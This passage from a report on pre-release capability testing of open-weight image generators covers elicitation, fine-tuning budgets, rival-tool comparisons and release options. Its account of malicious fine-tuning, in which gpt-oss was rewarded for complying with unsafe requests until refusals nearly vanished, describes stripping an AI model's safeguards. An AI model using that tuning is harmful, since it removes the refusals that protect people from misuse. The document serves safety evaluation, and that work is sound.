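| 3. Score likelihoods or probe activations | Established in research; using the results in a release decision is an inference |
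| 4. Fine-tune within a stated budget | OpenAI did this for a language model; applying it to perception in generators is an inference |
| 5. Compare with open specialist models | Comparing with existing tools is established; the choice of specialists is an inference |
| 6. Report settings and uncertainty | Established |

The order, roughly from cheap to expensive, is also an inference.

A tester can't try every task a generator might do, such as reading a clock, counting cattle or tracing a crack in a bridge. NAAIMES recommends deciding on the purpose of a test before choosing the test, which makes the number of tasks manageable. If the purpose is to inform a release decision, the tester can start from plausible misuses, such as searching footage, mapping a place, tracking a person or guiding a machine, and a few benchmarks for each will do. This will miss abilities that nobody has thought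 of, which is one reason to test again after release.

### Before any fine-tuning

A developer can search its own training data for masks and depth maps, which an outsider usually can't do. This search helps explain a good score and may suggest other tasks to test, but it doesn't change the risk, because users can get depth maps from Qwen-Image-Edit whether the model learned depth from examples or from making pictures.

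For prompting, NAAIMES recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets. The tester explores by hand with two to five items, adjusts prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items, and keeps the remaining 20–30% for the final score. NAAIMES lists adjusting prompts on the items used for the final score among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

The split has a price in precision. Lin and colleagues used 344 queries from ReasonSeg, the benchmark of indirect descriptions. Keeping about a quarter of them would leave some 80 for the final score. If the IoU of single answers has a standard deviation of 0.35 (an assumed value), the 95% margin of error is

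$$1.96 \times \frac{0.35}{\sqrt{80}} \approx 0.077$$

or 7.7 points either way, compared with 3.7 points for all 344. ReasonSeg also has a separate training set, so a tester can adjust prompts on that and keep every validation query for the final score.

Testers should look at the failed pictures as well as the score. Some failures, such as a good outline in the wrong colour or a tint over the whole photograph, are probably easy to fix. Others, such as marking the wrong person, may reflect a real limit. If a low score is mostly due to colour errors, testers have a strong reason to go on to fine-tuning.

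A poor result can also come from the test set-up. NAAIMES warns that compression or a wrong configuration can weaken a model in ways that are hard to detect from its average score. Di and colleagues, for example, tested FLUX.2 [dev] compressed to four bits per weight, so a release decision would need a run at full precision.

When prompts fail to elicit a capability, evaluators can still look for it with likelihood scores and probes. A good result suggests fine-tuning is likely to work. A poor one is less informative, since the tester may have read the wrong layer or noise level.

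### Choosing a fine-tuning budget

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. In one round of training, they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. They also trained the model to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser, and at hacking challenges, using a command line.

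The biology scores rose substantially, but the tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. Training on hacking made little difference. The score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version solved any of the larger simulated networks without hints.

The central idea of testing what a user could turn the weights into, not only the version on the download page, also applies to generators. But the results will probably differ. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to the browser and the end of refusals, whereas the open generators in the perception tests mostly returned bad masks, not refusals. Wallace and colleagues also suggest that hacking scores barely moved because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools. Most generators have had much less practice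 at painting masks, so fine-tuning can improve their performance more.

UK AISI matches its elicitation to the skills and resources of different attackers. For generators, that means stating who the imagined user is and what resources they have. Developers can be vague about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for linking its elicitation to attackers' resources, but noted that the company could have added details such as how much compute it would use for fine-tuning.

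An experiment by Jadon and colleagues shows that the amount of training matters. They trained FLUX.2 Klein 9B on a mixture weighted towards geometry and tested it at three points during training. The costs below are scaled from their reported 80 GPU-hours for 37,500 updates, assuming the same \$3 per GPU-hour as before.

| Updates | GPU-hours | Cost | Aligned depth, delta-1 | RefCOCOg, cIoU | SA-Co/Gold, cgF1 |
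|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21 | \$64 | 0.954 | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| 37,500 | 80 | \$240 | 0.964 | 36.7 | 18.3 |
| 50,000 | 107 | \$320 | 0.965 | 45.8 | 17.5 |

A tester who stopped at \$64 would find nearly all of the depth ability and conclude that the model could hardly segment anything. Only 8% of the examples involved finding an object from a phrase, and the model might have reached the higher score sooner with a larger share of them. The budget should therefore specify the data as well as the computing time.

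These prices also suggest that small developers can afford such tests. An adapter run on the 4B model takes about 144 GPU-hours, or \$430, and full fine-tuning costs about \$3,500. By the same estimate used for the EU thresholds, full fine-tuning takes about $1.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Training a generator at the EU's threshold for general-purpose models takes about 60 times as many. A developer can also reuse Jadon and colleagues' published recipe.

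Staff time may cost more than the processors, and testing robot control is much more expensive. Yu and colleagues' robot-video training of Wan would cost over \$32,000 at the same hourly price, not including any work with a real robot. NAAIMES acknowledges that nobody has settled what evaluators with small budgets should prioritize. For a small image developer, training an adapter on depth and segmentation is a reasonable minimum. But adapters do worse than full fine-tuning on semantic segmentation, so a poor adapter score on that task should not reassure evaluators.

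### What if fine-tuning teaches the skill?

A developer could object that fine-tuning tests the training examples more than the generator. Google's *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* argues that tuning only brings out an ability the generator already has, but the evidence from open models is mixed. Where the ability comes from matters for a claim about latent ability, but it matters less for a release decision because the user ends up with the same tool either way.

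What does matter is whether this generator makes the skill easier to get. Let $G(b)$ be the best score a user can reach by tuning the generator with budget $b$, and $R(b)$ the best score from any tool already available, tuned with the same budget if that helps. The capability that the release adds is then

$$\Delta(b) = G(b) - R(b)$$

If fine-tuning teaches the skill equally well to any large network, $\Delta$ is about zero and the release adds nothing to that task. If the generator needs far less data than other networks to learn the skill, $\Delta$ is large at small budgets, even if the other networks eventually match it.

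Measuring $R(b)$ properly requires tuning the rival models too. Wallace and colleagues did not tune the other open language models in their study, and they note that they therefore underestimated those models' worst case. This makes gpt-oss appear to add more risk than it does. For a generator, the fairest rivals are a specialist such as SAM 3 and a similar-sized model that learned from images without generating them.

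### FLUX.2 Klein 4B on ReasonSeg

The test of FLUX.2 Klein 4B on ReasonSeg shows that an evaluator's conclusion depends heavily on the step at which testing stops. Outsiders can learn little by auditing the training data, since even the related FLUX.2 [dev] has no public list of data sources.

The model scores 18.5 with the original queries as prompts and only 24.1 when they are rewritten as direct descriptions. Jadon and colleagues tried three language models as rewriters, and the scores stayed between 23.6 and 24.2. A tester who stopped here would report that the model can barely do the task.

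The activations are stronger evidence. Before any tuning, they match corresponding parts of different objects slightly better than DINOv3's do, though they locate an object in only 39.3% of photographs, compared with 54.8% for DINOv3's. These results are a good reason to take the next step, but they don't prove a hidden ability to segment.

After about 1,170 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, the model scores 74.6 on ReasonSeg. That score depends on training with the benchmark's own examples (a version trained without them scores 67.9) and on rewriting the queries (the score is 51.2 with the original ones). A user with a real task could label some examples and use a language model to rewrite queries, so 74.6 is a fair estimate of what a determined user could get, but not of what the generator had learned before fine-tuning.

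| Last step completed | ReasonSeg, gIoU | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18.5 | The model can't do the task |
| Prompting with rewritten queries | 24.1 | The model still can't do it |
| Fine-tuning | 74.6 | The model has a strong, unadvertised search capability |
| Comparison with SAM 3 guided by Gemini | 77.0 for the rival | The release adds little to what people can already do |

Prompt tests would let the developer release the model, but for the wrong reason. Fine-tuning without a comparison could reverse that decision and lead the developer to withhold the model for no benefit. The comparison reverses it again, because $\Delta$ for this task is 74.6 − 77.0, or −2.4 points. Gemini is a hosted model, but SAM 3 also scored 74.6 with an open-weight language model, and using that score as the comparison would make $\Delta$ zero.

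Neither gap is large enough to rank the two systems. With 344 queries and the same assumed spread as before, each score has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Fine-tuning also adds variation. When Jadon and colleagues fine-tuned the 9B model three times with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, the RefCOCOg scores were 34.7, 40.2 and 44.5. An accurate report would describe the tuned generator and SAM 3 as about level on this benchmark and limit the conclusion to still images, since ReasonSeg doesn't test descriptions of movement.

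Evaluators should report the prompt, decoding rule, training data, computing time and number of attempts next to each score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation method is a claim about a test configuration. It cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which elicitation changed the results on some agent tasks far more than a new model version did. FLUX.2 Klein scores 18.5 in one configuration and 74.6 in another, so neither score means much without its configuration.

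### Why a single test tends to score too low

Elicitation methods keep improving after a model's weights are public. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved a model as much as increasing its training compute five- to twentyfold would have. According to *The Elicitation Game*, researchers have sometimes brought out latent abilities long after a model's release.

Generators have made similar gains without any change to their weights. Jadon and colleagues raised the 9B model's Cityscapes score by about eight points by voting over several colour legends. When Lin and colleagues combined depth maps from different random seeds, the second five maps helped almost as much as the first five, so using more than ten would probably help further.

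Repeated attempts don't always help. When Wallace and colleagues had many copies of gpt-oss vote on biology questions, scores did not improve. Testers therefore have to try such methods on each kind of task rather than assume a fixed gain.

Choosing the wrong checkpoint can hide as much ability as a bad prompt. In one of Lin and colleagues' two long runs, the ReasonSeg score peaked at 44.0 after 20,000 updates and settled near 33.3, while the validation loss kept improving. A tester who kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss, as is usual, would have understated the model's ability by more than ten points. Stopping early does not always help, because in the other run the ReasonSeg score recovered late and finished at 42.7.

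Changes can be even more abrupt. When Lin and colleagues retrained all of Qwen's denoiser, its RefCOCOg score fell from 48.4 after 2,000 updates to 11.2 after 4,000, then rose to 24.1 by 10,000. An evaluator who tested only at 4,000 updates might have concluded that tuning had permanently destroyed the skill.

Evaluators should save many checkpoints, choose one by its decoded scores on a separate set of labelled pictures, and then run the final test once. Both Open Vision Banana projects instead chose checkpoints using the evaluation benchmarks themselves, which raises scores. For the 9B FLUX model, though, the increase is much smaller than the drop a badly chosen checkpoint can cause.

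Even a careful test goes out of date, because a better tuning recipe changes $G$ and a much better specialist changes $R$. A developer could repeat the test whenever someone publishes either one. The weights will already be public by then, but the new result can still inform users and the decision about the next version.

### Releasing unchanged, with or without disclosure

If a tuned generator does no better than tools people already have, releasing it unchanged is reasonable. OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company considered whether fine-tuning could bring the model to its "High" danger threshold in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. An internal advisory group concluded that the tuned model did not reach the threshold. On most of the biology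 tests, another open model already scored at or near the tuned model's level.

There is no equivalent threshold for segmentation or depth, so a decision about a generator must rely more on the comparison, which leaves it open to the "boiling frog" objection. A developer could at least set a limit based on use, such as the point at which a model reliably follows one person across many cameras.

Existing specialist models are a good argument for releasing FLUX.2 Klein, but only for the tasks those models can do. SAM 3 doesn't control a robot arm, and nobody has measured how well it finds events such as "the man who puts down his bag" in video. A developer whose generator does well at such a task can't cite SAM 3 as proof that the release adds nothing.

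Disclosure is the easiest response other than releasing the model unchanged. The developer adds the tested tasks, budgets, scores and rival tools to the model card, which takes little extra work once the tests are done. This would spare downstream companies from discovering the capabilities by accident. There is no direct evidence that disclosure reduces misuse, but it lets other people check the developer's reasoning and prepare for likely uses.

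Publishing the results could also advertise the misuse. In light of this risk, Wallace and colleagues described their training only in outline and kept the tuned weights private, judging that the benefits of openness outweighed the remaining danger. The concern is weak for ordinary segmentation and depth estimation, since Meta and ByteDance already promote better tools for those tasks. It is stronger when a generator can do something harmful that no open tool can. The developer could then publish the score and the budget, withhold the data and the recipe, and give the details to a government institute.

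### Delaying or staging the release

A staged release, with a hosted version first and the weights later, gives the developer time to reconsider releasing the weights. None of the ten video developers in Kamachee and colleagues' survey reported a staged release, so there is no record of how well it works for open generators.

Hosting would reveal some misuses, such as people asking an editor for masks of strangers in street scenes, but it would not show what people could do after fine-tuning unless the host also offered fine-tuning as a service. Developers might make better use of the delay by giving the weights to a few outside teams with a budget and a deadline. The drawbacks are a later launch and a period in which independent researchers can test only through prompts. The delay also protects nobody if a rival publishes a similar model in the meantime.

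### Removing training data

Filtering adult pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 seems to have reduced one kind of misuse. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but this had no clear effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such cut, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The cut was partial and the two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that complete removal would fail.

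Perception is even harder to remove, because a generator can learn it from ordinary photographs. Removing masks and depth maps from the training data would probably make it harder to elicit perception with prompts, but much less so with fine-tuning. The developer would also lose features that customers want, such as editing one object without changing the rest.

### Making the model resist fine-tuning

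Developers can also try to make the weights hard to retrain for a chosen task, without changing the data. SOPHON, a 2024 method that its developers tested on image classifiers and generators, simulates fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attempts make little progress. Wallace and colleagues write that future releases may need to prevent users from tuning a model towards certain tasks, which suggests that they did not consider the problem solved.

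Resistance to fine-tuning has to work against methods the developer did not simulate, including new data, different learning rates and adapters in other layers. A fair test would give an independent team the protected weights and the same budget as in the fourth step, then compare the cost of reaching a given score with and without the protection. Even a tenfold increase would raise the cost of tuning FLUX.2 Klein 4B to only about \$35,000, well within the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed.

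Blocking perception is also difficult because the generator appears to draw an object using the same layers that hold its outline. Chen and colleagues moved objects in generated pictures by changing that internal outline. Destroying this information would probably damage the pictures, but a new decoder could read it if it were left intact. The protected model might also be harder to fine-tune for harmless purposes, such as teaching it a drawing style.

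### Withholding the weights

Of these responses, only withholding the weights reliably stops outsiders from fine-tuning a particular model, provided nobody steals them. It is also the easiest to reverse, since the developer can still publish the weights later.

Withholding a generator's weights would hurt people who need them. Researchers could no longer probe the activations or rerun an old version, and a hospital could not use the model while keeping its scans on its own computers. The benefit depends on what else is available. Withholding FLUX.2 Klein today would not keep segmentation from anyone, because people could still download SAM 3 and Wan 2.2. Withholding makes most sense for a generator that clearly beats every open tool at a harmful task after modest tuning, and no published test has found one whose perception abilities meet that standard.
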